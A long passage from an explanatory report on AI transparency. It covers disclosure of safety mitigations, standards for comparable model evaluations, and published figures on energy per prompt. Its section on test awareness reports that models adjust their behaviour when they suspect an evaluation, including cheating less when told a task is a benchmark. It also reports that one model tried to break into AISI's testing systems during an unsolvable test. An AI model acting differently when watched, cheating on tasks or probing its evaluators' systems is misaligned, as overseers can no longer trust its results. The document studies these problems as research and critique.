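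Companies have good reasons not to publish everything about their mitigations. An attacker who knows what a filter detects can try to avoid it, and anyone who reads a collection of successful attacks can repeat them. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their system for this reason. Even a summary can help attackers, who could use a table of failure rates by subject to choose which company's product to try first and what to ask it.

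The legal risk is just as real, and it isn't limited to giving plaintiffs evidence. A company that promises to keep jailbreak success below 1% breaks that promise if the rate reaches 1.2%, but a rival that promised only "robust safeguards" could have the same rate without breaking its promise. Stelling and colleagues respond that this exposure is part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. They are right about the purpose, but the first company to publish a number still takes on a risk that its vaguer rivals avoid.

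Companies also argue that frameworks have to change quickly. A detailed promise about today's filter could oblige a company to keep using it after a better one exists, or to run tests that are no longer useful for new models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* therefore advises companies to state how they will update their frameworks and what will trigger an update.

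Most companies withhold much more than these arguments justify. The security argument is strong for the filter's code, its training examples and the prompts that defeated it, but weak for aggregate results. Anthropic published its refusal rates, false refusals and computing costs while withholding sensitive details, and an attacker learns almost nothing useful from knowing that the filter raised the refusal rate from 14% to 95%. Competitors and outside testers can measure a released model's failure rate themselves anyway.

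If publishing a result would point attackers to a weakness, the company can fix the weakness first and publish afterwards, as software companies commonly do with security flaws. The delay needs a limit, or companies could use it to avoid publishing at all. This approach also works poorly for models with openly available weights, because the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

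The need for change is a reason to date each version and explain what changed. The Seoul signatories had already agreed to explain publicly why their approaches changed. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. Without a record of changes, an outsider can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. A company could also commit to a fixed outcome, such as a maximum success rate after a set amount of expert effort, and remain free to change the filter.

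Some details should go only to people who can use them safely. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) discusses the Seoul promise to share fuller information with governments and other trusted bodies. Confidential filing addresses the security objection well if the recipient can protect the files, but it only partly addresses the legal objection, because a regulator may act on what it reads.

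Wang and colleagues found that by the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic, of the 16 companies that had made promises to the White House, had shown that they voluntarily shared non-public risk information with the government. Both shared it through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models. Other companies may have shared information without announcing it, but outsiders had no way to know.

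## Evaluation standards: attempts to make tests comparable, 2022 to 2026

Readers can compare Gray Swan's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon because one organisation tested both. Most published scores, however, come from companies testing their own models in their own ways. Even two honest testers can get different results from the same model.

### Why honest tests disagree

Differences in prompts are the most familiar reason test results aren't comparable, as in Google's comparison of Gemini with GPT-4. Using identical prompts doesn't fully solve the problem, because a prompt can suit one model and confuse another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from government bodies in nine countries and the EU, recommends that testers always grade answers the same way but choose prompts to fit the purpose. To find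 out what a model can do at its best, a tester should look for the prompt that suits it.

Tools and computing budget also change scores. A model with a web browser can look up facts it would otherwise have to recall, and it can sometimes find the test answers online. Many models have a setting that controls how much reasoning they do before answering. Higher settings generally raise both the score and the cost.

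The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving any task in a test, and its attempts are independent. With one attempt per task, it scores 40%. If the tester allows five attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the score is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If at least three of the five must succeed, the score is 32%. A programmer whose software checks every answer automatically may care most about the 92%, but a company that will act on the first answer should plan on the 40%.

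Free-text answers are harder to grade than multiple-choice ones because two correct answers can use entirely different words. Language models are the best automatic tools for recognising that such answers mean the same thing, so testers often use one model to grade another. Unless they compare the model's grades with human ones, they can't tell whether a low score reflects poor answers or poor grading.

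Testers may also have different versions of the model without knowing it. Several cloud companies can host the same model, and some run it at lower numerical precision or accept shorter inputs. Answers vary slightly even with the randomness setting at zero, partly because hosts process requests in batches. Train-test overlap can also raise a score even if every setting is the same.

Sampling error would remain even if testers agreed on everything else. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, includes only some of the questions its authors could have asked. If a model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly, the usual approximation gives:

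Standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

95% interval = 70 ± 1.96 × 3.24 ≈ 70 ± 6.4, or about 64% to 76%

This calculation assumes the 200 questions are a random sample of a much larger set. Running the same questions again reduces the noise from the model's varying answers, but it doesn't make up for the small sample. To narrow the interval to one point either way, the tester would need about 8,100 questions.

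A second model that scored 76% on a different 200 questions might be no better than the first, because the 95% interval for the 6-point difference is about 9 points either way. If both models answered the same questions, the tester can learn more by comparing them question by question. Suppose they differ on 28 questions, and the second model gets 20 of those right and the first gets 8. The difference is still 6 points, but its interval shrinks to about 5 points either way, which is enough to conclude that the second model is probably better. Outsiders can't do this calculation from two published averages, because it requires both models' results on each question.

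### HELM and shared software

In 2022, models were hard to compare because developers had often tested them on different tasks. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford addressed this in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), published that November. They chose 16 core "scenarios", including question answering and summarisation, and ran 30 models from 12 organisations on them. Before HELM, the average model had been tested on only 17.9% of those scenarios, and some prominent models had none in common. HELM raised the average to 96%.

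HELM also used seven measures, including accuracy, calibration, robustness, bias and efficiency, and applied them in 98 of the 112 possible combinations of scenario and measure. Every model received prompts in the same format, normally with five worked examples.

The Stanford team ran the tests themselves, so companies only had to give them access to a model. This made the results comparable, but companies could still publish other scores from their own tests at launch. The uniform format could also understate the ability of a model that needed a different prompt. HELM's core scenarios did not test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or carry out a long task with tools.

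Shared software lets different people run a test in the same way. EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness did this for many academic benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released its Inspect toolkit in 2024, and in June 2026 it announced that it was also releasing parts of the other software it uses for evaluations. Inspect and a similar Singaporean tool, Moonshot, include many public benchmarks. They send the questions, handle errors and keep logs, so testers don't have to write that code themselves and risk making mistakes in it.

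Users still choose the settings, so two people can run the same benchmark in Inspect with different prompts and reasoning effort and publish different scores. Others can repeat a test only if the tester also publishes the settings. Only two of the 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index released the code and prompts for their capability tests.

### Overlap and leaderboards

No software can detect train-test overlap reliably without the training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examined 30 models and found usable information on overlap for nine. The developers of four had released their training data under open licences, so anyone could measure the overlap. The developers of the other five had published overlap statistics and explained how they calculated them. Zhang and colleagues added information on three more models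 after contacting developers.

"Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap" argues that a developer who reports a score on a public test should also publish either the training data or statistics on how much of the test appears in it. The request is modest because these statistics reveal little about the rest of the data. Contacting developers produced overlap information for three more models, which suggests that some developers had not reported it simply out of habit. But voluntary reporting had not become normal a year later, when none of the companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index disclosed overlap for its flagship model.

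Another way to prevent memorisation is to test models on new questions. On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, members of the public ask whatever they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues' *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows how some developers could still gain an advantage.

A few providers were able to test several versions of a model privately and withdraw scores they didn't want. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. This practice can raise a developer's published score through sampling error alone. If 27 versions each had a true score of 70% and each answered a different set of 200 questions, the best result would on average be about 6 points too high, and a reader who saw only that result could not tell.

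Access to data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%. In their experiments, even limited extra data from the Arena improved results by up to 112% in relative terms on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, though the gains may not carry over to other work. These findings show that a common test doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The organiser also has to limit private attempts, publish every score and give developers equal access to the data.

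### STREAM

Scores on dangerous capabilities are also hard to compare, because developers often use private tests that nobody else can run. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting such tests in system cards, beginning with benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. They came from research groups including METR, SecureBio and Stanford HAI, and consulted 23 experts, some at AI companies.

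STREAM has 28 criteria. Some apply only to human graders or only to automatic ones, and others depend on whether people took the same test for comparison, so a typical test has to meet 22 or 23. The developer should explain which threat the test relates to and what result would establish or rule out a dangerous capability. It should also report the exact model version, which safeguards were active, how testers tried to get the best performance, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and any notable disagreement over what the results mean.

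In one example from McCaslin and colleagues, OpenAI tested its o3 model on a published biology benchmark but turned the multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but readers could not compare the result directly with scores on the original, so they needed to know exactly what OpenAI had changed.

STREAM suggests that developers omit from the public report any details that might help an attacker, give those details to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

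STREAM is voluntary and covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could satisfy every criterion with a test too easy to reveal anything, although the report would give readers enough information to notice. A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared three system cards from spring 2025 with the criteria. All three predate STREAM, so the comparison gives a baseline for later cards but is not evidence that companies have adopted the standard.

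### Official standards in 2026

The US standards agency NIST has the most work under way, much of it still in draft. On 30 January 2026 it opened a consultation on AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, but the International Network's guide, which builds on AI 800-2, still cited the draft in July.

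A companion document from NIST, AI 800-3, deals with sampling error. It applies a statistical model to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and separates the sources of variation in the scores, which often gives a more precise estimate of uncertainty than current methods do.

In July, NIST also launched a testing programme called AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that it would use exclusive data to grade models. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, developers don't see the questions in advance, and the programme is starting with models that handle both images and text. This is the most direct official response to train-test overlap so far, though NIST will have to keep replacing or protecting the questions as developers submit more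 models.

In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have worked mainly on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and missed their original 2025 deadline. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models can instead follow an EU code of practice, which requires their evaluations to have internal validity (the test measures what the provider claims), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can obtain the result again). ISO, the international standards organisation, has published ISO/IEC 42001, under which IBM was certified, and a 2022 specification, TS 4213, for measuring how well programs sort items into categories.

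| Official work | What it fixes | Who follows it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | How to plan, run and report an automated benchmark | Anyone who chooses to | Other kinds of test |
| NIST AI Technology Evaluation | Overlap, by using unseen questions | NIST runs the tests | At first, most uses of language models |
| International Network's guide | Settings, attempts, grading, uncertainty and records | Mainly outside evaluators, voluntarily | Agents, safeguards, uplift and how to interpret results |
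| EU code of practice | Basic requirements for valid, repeatable tests | Providers of systemic-risk models that signed it | A common set of tests |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and TS 4213 | Company management processes, and accuracy at sorting | Organisations that choose to | How to test a foundation model's dangerous capabilities |

The omissions are a serious problem because companies' safety frameworks rely on the missing kinds of test to determine whether a model is safe to release. These tests measure whether safeguards withstand attack, whether a model tends to misbehave, and how much it helps a person do something dangerous. Researchers measure that help, which they call "uplift", by comparing people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as a search engine. The official guidance is most detailed for fixed sets of questions, which are easier to standardise.

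A single average can also hide how reliable an agent is (agents are models that use tools to carry out long tasks). One agent might succeed at each task in 70% of attempts, while another always completes the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest. Both score 70%, but a customer can rely on the second agent for the tasks it completes. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed NIST towards research on this kind of reliability.

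The US government has begun working on the harder tests. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry risks, through a partnership with NIST's AI centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). On 24 November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a consultation on uplift tests that runs until 22 February 2027. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders can't use an unpublished framework to compare developers' results, even if developers use it themselves.

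The International Network recommends that testers refine prompts on one part of a benchmark and report the final score on another, so that they don't tune the prompt to the questions they report. It suggests reserving 20–30% of the questions for the final score as a starting point. This makes it hard to combine careful prompting with a precise score on a small benchmark. If testers reserve 25% of a 200-question benchmark, the final score rests on 50 questions, and the confidence interval around a score of 70% is about 13 points either way, twice as wide as with all 200. The Network acknowledges that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions in each part matters more.

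### When a model suspects a test

All these rules assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

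A model can consider that possibility without believing it, or believe it without acting differently. Readers therefore can't tell from the 96% figure how far to adjust the model's test results. The figure also isn't directly comparable with earlier ones, because the tests and definitions differ. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), for example, reports rates rising from 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% for some experimental models. Despite these differences, the upward direction is hard to dismiss.

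Anthropic's own measure comes closer to what readers need. It uses tools that examine a model's internal activity to count the test transcripts in which awareness of a test seems to have shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticizes Anthropic's system card for giving little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because a reader who knows only the 43% can't tell which way to correct the results.

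The evidence is mixed on which way models' awareness of being tested biases the results. Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed this awareness and less when they strengthened it, so a test would make models look safer than they are. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) also write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already affected alignment test results.

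OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed the results substantially, with correct and false descriptions moving them in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose. For example, a model might mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence and ignore a warning it would otherwise have heeded.

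A small experiment shows what this can do to a comparison. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without a line stating that it was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour":

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
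| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.1 cheated 1.7 times as often as Fable 5.2 without the line and nearly 8 times as often with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single artificial task. The result also fits Hsu and Arnesen's better than it first appears to, because the added line hints at what the test measures. Giving two models the same prompt doesn't make the comparison fair if only one of them reacts to such hints.

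Cheating threatens capability scores as well. AISI describes a cybersecurity test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because the program that detects cheating can miss cases.

One partial remedy is to build tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers take conversations from a recent model, remove identifying details, and have an unreleased model continue them. These conversations should give the model fewer hints that it is being tested than invented scenarios do. But people may ask a more capable model for things they never asked the old one. Also, only the provider holds the recent conversations, so outside testers have to use public collections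 such as WildChat. OpenAI has rerun about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five of its models to see whether the rates of bad behaviour match those in real use, a comparison that outsiders could not have made.

### Would a standard freeze bad tests?

A standard written in 2022 might well have required five worked examples and had no rule on reasoning effort, because models then had no such setting. It would not have mentioned test awareness. Developers also have a reason to train for a test once its score affects sales or legal duties, as they did for the Arena. If a regulator wrote a particular set of questions into law, it could end up requiring companies to pass a test that no longer measured anything useful.

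Without a standard, companies can choose whichever prompt, number of attempts or model version gives the best result, and customers can't tell a better model from a more generous test. The problem is worse for safety. If one company tests for weapons knowledge with safeguards on and another with them off, their claims that their models are below a danger threshold aren't comparable. A model could also appear to pass a safety test because the tester didn't try hard enough to get its best performance.

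The argument about freezing is strong against fixing the questions and weak against fixing what testers report. The formula for a confidence interval won't go out of date when a new model appears, and a tester will always need to name the version. A standard can therefore settle reporting now, put expiry dates on methods and leave the questions to organisations that can replace them. A usable one would specify:

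- **The claim.** What the test measures, and what result would change the tester's conclusion, written down before the test begins.
- **The model.** The exact version, the host, the tools available and which safeguards were on.
- **The effort.** Prompts, reasoning effort, attempts per question and total computing cost, with every configuration the tester tried. A score meant for comparison should use common settings, and a score meant to show how dangerous a model could be should use the best settings the tester can find.
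- **The grading.** The rules for a correct answer and, for automatic graders, how often they agree with people.
- **The result.** The number of questions, the interval and the score on each question, with a separate score for questions that were in the training data.
- **Test awareness.** How often the model appeared to suspect a test, and how its behaviour changed when testers added or removed hints.

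STREAM proposes sending secret questions and dangerous prompts to an independent body. Small evaluators may not be able to afford everything on the list, and the International Network doesn't specify what they should do first. They should probably start by recording the settings and the results for each question. Other people can use those records to calculate an uncertainty interval or check the grading later, but they can't recover a setting that nobody wrote down.

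## Energy per prompt: what companies began to publish, 2025 to 2026

Providers also have no agreed way to measure the energy a model uses after its release. In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Mistral each published figures for a single use of its chatbot, using its own unit and method.

A developer trains a model once, but people may use it for years. Engineers call this use inference. GPT-3's final training run took 1,287 megawatt-hours, enough for about 3.8 billion ChatGPT prompts (requests from users) at the energy per prompt OpenAI gave in 2025. News outlets reported that summer that ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion prompts a day. On those figures, ChatGPT used as much electricity every day and a half as that training run. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) states that inference took about three-fifths of the energy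 Google reported for machine learning even before ChatGPT existed.

### How Google measured a prompt

An AI chip usually works on many prompts at once, so nobody can read the energy of one prompt off a meter. A provider instead adds up the energy of its machines over a day or longer and divides by the number of prompts:

Energy per prompt = (AI chips at work + host machines + idle reserve + overhead) ÷ prompts served

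Host machines are the ordinary processors and memory that feed data to the AI chips. The idle reserve is the set of machines the provider keeps running in case traffic surges or other machines fail. Overhead, which PUE measures, is mostly cooling and power conversion.

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, describe how Google did this for its Gemini app. All of them worked at Google, and one was David Patterson, who had led the 2021 correction of the architecture search estimate. They listed every model behind the app, including small ones that classify prompts and rank answers. They then read the power drawn at the machines' power supplies, logged how long each machine worked or waited, and added the overhead. For May 2025 they put the "median" text prompt at 0.24 watt-hours (Wh):

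| Part | Wh per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 | 58% |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 | 8% |

The figure for the same app falls to 0.10 Wh when it covers only the AI chips in the 10% of data centres that used the least energy per prompt. Counting only the chips lowers the result by a factor of 1.7, and counting only those data centres lowers it by a further factor of 1.4. Google's executives wrote, in a passage quoted in RCR Wireless' *What's the environmental cost of that Gemini prompt?*, that the narrower figure "substantially underestimates the real operational footprint of AI".

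A rival could exploit the difference. If it published 0.15 Wh on the narrow boundary, its figure would look lower than Google's 0.24 Wh, but on the wider boundary it might be about 0.36 Wh.

Even the wider boundary leaves out training, the internet connection and the user's device. It also covers only text prompts in the Gemini app, not Google's AI answers in Search. A Google vice president explained this exclusion in TechRepublic's *Google Claims One Gemini AI Prompt Uses Five Drops of Water* by saying that people use the two products very differently. That is a fair reason to report them separately, but Google did not publish a figure for Search.

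### What the median hides

To estimate the energy used by Google's median prompt, Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and found which model handled the middle prompt. They reported that model's average, not the median of individually measured prompts.

Suppose an app receives 100 prompts. A small model answers 60 of them at an average of 0.2 Wh, a medium one answers 30 at 0.5 Wh, and a large one answers 10 at 5 Wh. The median prompt uses 0.2 Wh by Google's method. The total is 77 Wh, or a mean of 0.77 Wh per prompt, so multiplying the median by 100 would miss about three-quarters of the electricity.

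Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very demanding prompts can distort a mean. The median makes sense for describing what a typical user does, but a grid planner also needs to know about the demanding prompts because they use electricity too.

The choice of the median over the mean also affects Google's best-known claim, that the energy of the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to fuller use of the machines. The better models include small ones, such as Gemini Flash, that Google trained with the help of larger ones. If Google moves ordinary prompts to a smaller model, the median falls immediately, even if the most demanding prompts become more common. The claim is therefore good evidence that ordinary prompts came to take much less energy to answer, but weak evidence about the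 mean.

### OpenAI and Mistral

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the company's figure for energy per query in parentheses in a blog post about the future of AI. Willison (2025) quotes him as writing that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours", along with 0.000085 gallons of water. Altman compared the energy to what an oven uses in a little over a second. He did not explain what counts as a query, which models the average covers or what the measurement includes. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton welcomed a real number to counter inflated estimates but noted that much was missing.

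Altman's energy figure is plausible for ordinary chat. The research group Epoch AI estimated about 0.3 Wh earlier in 2025, using assumptions about the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o model and the chips it ran on. Altman's water figure comes to about 0.95 litres per kilowatt-hour, close to the 1.15 litres that Google's data centres evaporate for cooling, so he probably left out the water that power stations use. If his "average" is a mean, it is also better than Google's median for estimating a total.

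Mistral, a French provider, took a different approach. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) presents a life-cycle analysis, which also counts impacts such as the manufacture of servers. Mistral carried it out with a consultancy, Carbone 4, and the French ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies reviewed it. A 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat, caused 1.14 grams of CO2e and used 45 millilitres of water. (A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.)

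The answer also used up materials equivalent to 0.16 milligrams of antimony. Life-cycle analysts use antimony, a scarce metal, as a common unit for the depletion of metals and minerals. By Mistral's conversion, extracting about 0.07 milligrams of gold causes the same depletion. Neither Google nor OpenAI published anything comparable.

Mistral also reported 20,400 tonnes of CO2e and 281,000 cubic metres of water for its Large 2 model. It introduces these figures as the footprint of "training", then describes them as the impact "after 18 months of usage", as of January 2025. It had released Large 2 only six months before that date, so the 18 months may include development. Readers can't tell how much of the total came from training. Mistral recommends that companies calculate inference's share of the whole life-cycle impact, which would answer the question, but it suggests making disclosure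 of that share optional and did not give its own.

### Why the figures can't be ranked

| | OpenAI | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measured | "Average" ChatGPT query | Median Gemini app text prompt | 400-token Le Chat answer |
| Energy | 0.34 Wh | 0.24 Wh | Not given |
| Emissions | Not given | 0.03 g CO2e, market-based | 1.14 g CO2e, location-based |
| Water | 0.3 mL | 0.26 mL | 45 mL |
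| Materials | Not given | Not given | 0.16 mg antimony equivalent |
| Boundary | Not stated | Machines in use and idle, plus overhead; emissions also cover hardware manufacture | Life cycle, without the user's device |

Mistral's emissions per prompt are nearly 40 times Google's, but a large part of the gap comes from accounting. Google based its figure on 94 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, after subtracting the clean power it had bought. Without that subtraction, its electricity averaged 345 grams. On a location-based count like Mistral's, a Gemini prompt would emit about 0.09 grams including hardware, and the gap would shrink to a factor of 12.

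The remaining gap could come from the model, the length of the answer, the local grid or the treatment of manufacturing emissions. Converting Mistral's emissions back to energy doesn't show which, because the result depends on the carbon intensity assumed for the grid. If all 1.14 grams came from electricity, the answer would have used 3.3 Wh at Google's 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, but 20 Wh at the 57 grams that Luccioni and colleagues used for France. Mistral says its chips are often in regions with carbon-intensive power, but it doesn't give the locations or say how much of the 1.14 grams came from manufacturing.

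The water figures differ by a factor of about 170, and they probably measure different things. Google counts the water that evaporates in cooling its data centres. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, reports that researchers object that the real figure is far higher when it includes the water that power plants use. A life-cycle analysis normally includes that water.

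Even the two energy figures can't be ranked, because Google's is a median and OpenAI's is an average. Google's could be lower because Gemini is more efficient, or because a few prompts use far more energy than the rest, which raises the average above the median.

### Little new company data in 2026

Google's 2026 sustainability page, *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, still relies on the analysis from May 2025. According to a footnote, the figure may change as models and users' behaviour change, and nobody has independently verified it. In September, Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported that no AI company had published a comparison of its own models' energy use. A customer choosing between a company's small and large models would need that comparison.

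Eric Masanet, who studies data centres at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) that most or all of the technology industry's company-wide reports have no separate line for AI. Raimonde and Maxwell (2026) reported in *AI Giants Are Quiet on Climate in Sign of Post-ESG Wall Street* that OpenAI and Anthropic had published no sustainability reports as of August, although a California law was about to require some emissions data from both.

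In the 2025 paper *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Strubell and colleagues argued that when companies withhold data, weak estimates spread in its place. Newspapers had already misreported Strubell's own 2019 estimate. Energy estimates for a single chatbot prompt vary. A 2023 estimate of 3 Wh assumed older chips and a much less efficient model than Epoch AI assumed in 2025. Peters (2025) cites an outside estimate of up to 40 Wh for OpenAI's GPT-5, almost 120 times the average Altman gave.

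### Measuring open models

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork with open models by running them on their own hardware. Two projects do this regularly and get quite different results.

AI Energy Score, led by Luccioni at Hugging Face, runs every language model on the same type of Nvidia chip, one request at a time, and gives each a star rating. ML.ENERGY tries to imitate a busy commercial service, which handles requests in batches. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, and in a batch of 50 requests, one reading serves all 50 users for only a little more energy than serving one. AI Energy Score's approach makes comparisons simple but probably overstates the energy a large provider uses. ML.ENERGY's is more realistic, but its results depend on the batch size.

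The choice of measurement method can affect the reported energy per prompt more than the choice of model. Elsworth and colleagues point out that two methods gave results a factor of six apart for the same version of Meta's Llama 3.1. One implied about 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour, or 1.7 Wh per prompt, and the other about 3,600, or 0.28 Wh per prompt.

Reasoning models use more energy because they write out long intermediate steps before answering, and each extra token takes computation. In December 2025, AI Energy Score found that, on 1,000 written prompts, models with reasoning switched on used an average of 30 times as much energy as models without it (Fortune, 2025). Two months later, ML.ENERGY added reasoning tasks and newer Nvidia chips to its own tests (*Release*, 2026).

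Energy per prompt can be an unfair way to compare models, because one that reasons for longer may also get more answers right. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes, and Hardware* uses energy per correct answer instead. Among open models that scored above 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh depending on the model and the hardware, a 33-fold difference that a buyer could not see from the scores alone. These figures cover only the graphics chips, and few everyday prompts are competition problems.

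### Agents

The prompt is a poor unit for measuring an agent's energy use, because one sentence from a programmer may set off dozens of steps in which the model reads files, writes code, runs it and tries again.

In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated how much electricity he used over eight weeks in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The software records every call to the model, and his 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls and 3.2 billion tokens. He estimated that this took about 170 kilowatt-hours, or 150 Wh per prompt, around 600 times as much as a median Gemini prompt. At chatbot rates, the same prompts would have used about 0.3 kilowatt-hours.

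Hausfather's token counts are exact, but he had to estimate the energy they used. About 96% of the tokens were text that the model had already processed and was rereading from a cache. He assumed that rereading a token takes 10% of the energy of processing a new one, because Anthropic charges about 10% as much for it. Across other assumptions and three published methods, his estimate ranged from 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours. Even the lowest value is about 250 times the chatbot figure, so the main finding holds. He also describes himself as an unusually heavy user.

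Hausfather compares his results with three other estimates and attributes the differences mainly to how people use agents. The writer Hannah Ritchie's figure for a heavy user, 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, is close to his own average of 3.0. The other two estimates differ from each other by a factor of 66 per token. The analyst Simon Couch put a typical session of 592,000 tokens at 41 Wh, while a calculator by the writer Andy Masley gives 459 Wh for a session of 100,000 tokens. The two may count re-read text differently, which would be another boundary problem, in this case about which tokens to include.

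### Estimating closed models from outside

Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can directly measure how much energy the models most people use consume. Hugging Face researchers measured the energy use of the open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025, but ChatGPT runs on different models.

Companies can take part in AI Energy Score without handing over a model. According to the project's *Submission Portal*, a developer can run the benchmark on its own computers and upload the logs, and the project publishes the energy results without the proprietary settings. The developer has to vouch that the logs are unaltered, so the results would still depend on the company's own data. But this option weakens the argument that publishing comparable figures would reveal trade secrets.

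In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, launched a method called CLEER to estimate the energy use of closed models. Its researchers ran more than 20 open models on known hardware over 2,400 times. They matched each closed model to the open models with the most similar observed performance, and used the measurements to estimate a range for the closed model's energy use.

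They found that choosing a different model for the same task could change energy use more than 30-fold. On the same model, a typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session, and a heavy one used over 100 times as much. Hausfather's factor of 600 may be consistent with these figures, because he compared single prompts and a chat session can contain many. Price did not reliably indicate energy use, since the cheaper model had the higher estimate in about one comparison in five.

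The estimates depend on the matching, which is uncertain because two models can respond at the same speed while running on different numbers of chips or with different batch sizes, and only the provider knows the actual setup. The researchers couldn't measure energy on Google's own chips, so they anchored the Gemini estimates to Google's published figure, and those estimates therefore can't serve as an independent check on Google.

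The assumptions about data centres also have a large effect. By default, the *CLEER Dashboard* assumes a PUE of 1.45 and electricity from on-site gas generators at 640 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, though users can change both settings. Google's PUE is 1.09 and its market-based figure is 94 grams. With CLEER's defaults, the electricity for the median Gemini prompt would emit about 0.2 grams, nine times what Google reports for the same computation.

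The Sustainable AI Group has a commercial interest in the subject, because it works with companies on their AI emissions and plans to offer its data through a paid or licensed feed. Its chief executive, Boris Gamazaychikov, told Heatmap that he hoped any provider that thought the estimates were wrong would "come out and prove it with some actual data".

### Small prompts, large totals

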